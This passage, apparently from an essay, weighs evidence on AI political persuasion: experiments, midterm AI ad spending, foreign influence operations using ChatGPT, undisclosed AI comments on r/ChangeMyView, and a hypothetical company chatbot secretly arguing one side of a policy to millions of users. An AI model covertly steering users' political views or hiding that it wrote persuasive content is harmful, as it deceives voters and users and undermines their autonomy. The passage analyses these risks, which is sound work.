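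An AI caller or texter could also damage a campaign in ways that opinion questions don't measure. A voter might accept the argument about tuition fees but resent the candidate for having a machine deliver it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research forces participants to see the messages and doesn't examine whether people consider such outreach legitimate.

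In other cases, exposure is guaranteed. People whose job is to audit an AI system have to read what it writes, and someone who asks a chatbot how to vote has already chosen to read its answer. We can learn little from Kalla's average about persuasion in either case.

A near-zero effect in everyday use is also weak evidence against rare but severe harm. FAR.AI, a research organization, argues in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* that even a low success rate matters when the subject is a serious crime, and that an attempt that seems to fail may still influence vulnerable people who weren't tested. If a chatbot could talk one user in 10,000 into violence, a group of 1,053 people would have only about a 10% chance of including any such user.

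### Where are the effects in the real world?

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues from elections and social media instead of experiments. Campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere can now use models that beat expert persuaders in studies. Tadepalli reasons that if this ability worked outside studies, its effects should be visible by now, and that they aren't.

How much this argument proves depends on how likely an effect would be to show up. In the language of probability:

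new odds of an effect = old odds × P(nothing visible if there is an effect) / P(nothing visible if there is none)

The absence of visible effects is a good reason to reject the most dramatic predictions about AI and elections, but it can't rule out effects large enough to decide a close race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that observers would notice a 5-point swing caused by AI 90% of the time, but a 0.3-point swing only 2% of the time. Seeing nothing would then cut the odds of a 5-point swing by 90%, but the odds of a 0.3-point swing by only 2%.

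Tadepalli's election evidence can't rule out a small effect from AI ads. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, and Republicans, who accounted for about 90% of the spending, lost badly. Polls in key races also underestimated Democrats by about four points, whereas a late swing caused by Republican AI ads should have made Republicans beat their polls. But poll errors of several points have many possible causes and would hide a small AI effect. Polls would also have already counted voters whom the ads persuaded early, so that effect would not appear as a polling error. There was no comparison group either, so we can't tell whether Republicans would have done slightly worse without the ads.

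Most of this spending also went to something different from what the experiments tested. An AI-generated ad is a video that viewers can't answer, and its main advantage may be that it is cheap to make. The models that beat debaters used long text conversations full of factual claims. The reply rate to AI texts, which Tadepalli also cites, is much better evidence because it measures whether people respond at all, a step the experiments skip. Of the 1.7% who replied, only 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about 0.2% to 0.3% of everyone the campaign targeted.

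Tadepalli also gives foreign influence operations as an example. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These operations clearly failed, but OpenAI can report only the ones it catches, and the first report came out in 2024, before the models that outperformed experts.

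Tadepalli also asks whether readers have ever seen a bot account change anyone's mind. Most people probably haven't, but they wouldn't notice an effective covert account. Gülen's *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI’s quiet power to persuade* (2025) describes researchers who posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The comments changed more minds than human ones did, and users didn't know that an AI had written them. The forum is unusually receptive, so this is weak evidence about social media in general, but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that people would notice.

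### Small shifts across many users

Even Kalla's near-zero effect could matter if a company's chatbot had that effect on all its users. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users secretly argued for one side of a policy, and half of its users started out on the other side. A shift of 1 percentage point among those 50 million people would change the minds of 500,000 people.

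This calculation counts only opponents because the stealth chatbot in the experiment argued against each person's existing view. It is also very uncertain. Under the same assumptions about group sizes, the interval for the 1-point shift is about −3 to 5 percentage points, so the chatbot might produce no net change or win over 2.5 million people. Even people who change their opinion on an economic policy may not change their vote.

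Rival chatbots could push users in the other direction, and a company would risk a scandal if anyone found the instruction. But a company that runs a popular assistant already has its users' attention, so it wouldn't have to pay to recruit them. Recruitment made up nearly all of the chatbot's cost in the simulation by Chen and colleagues.
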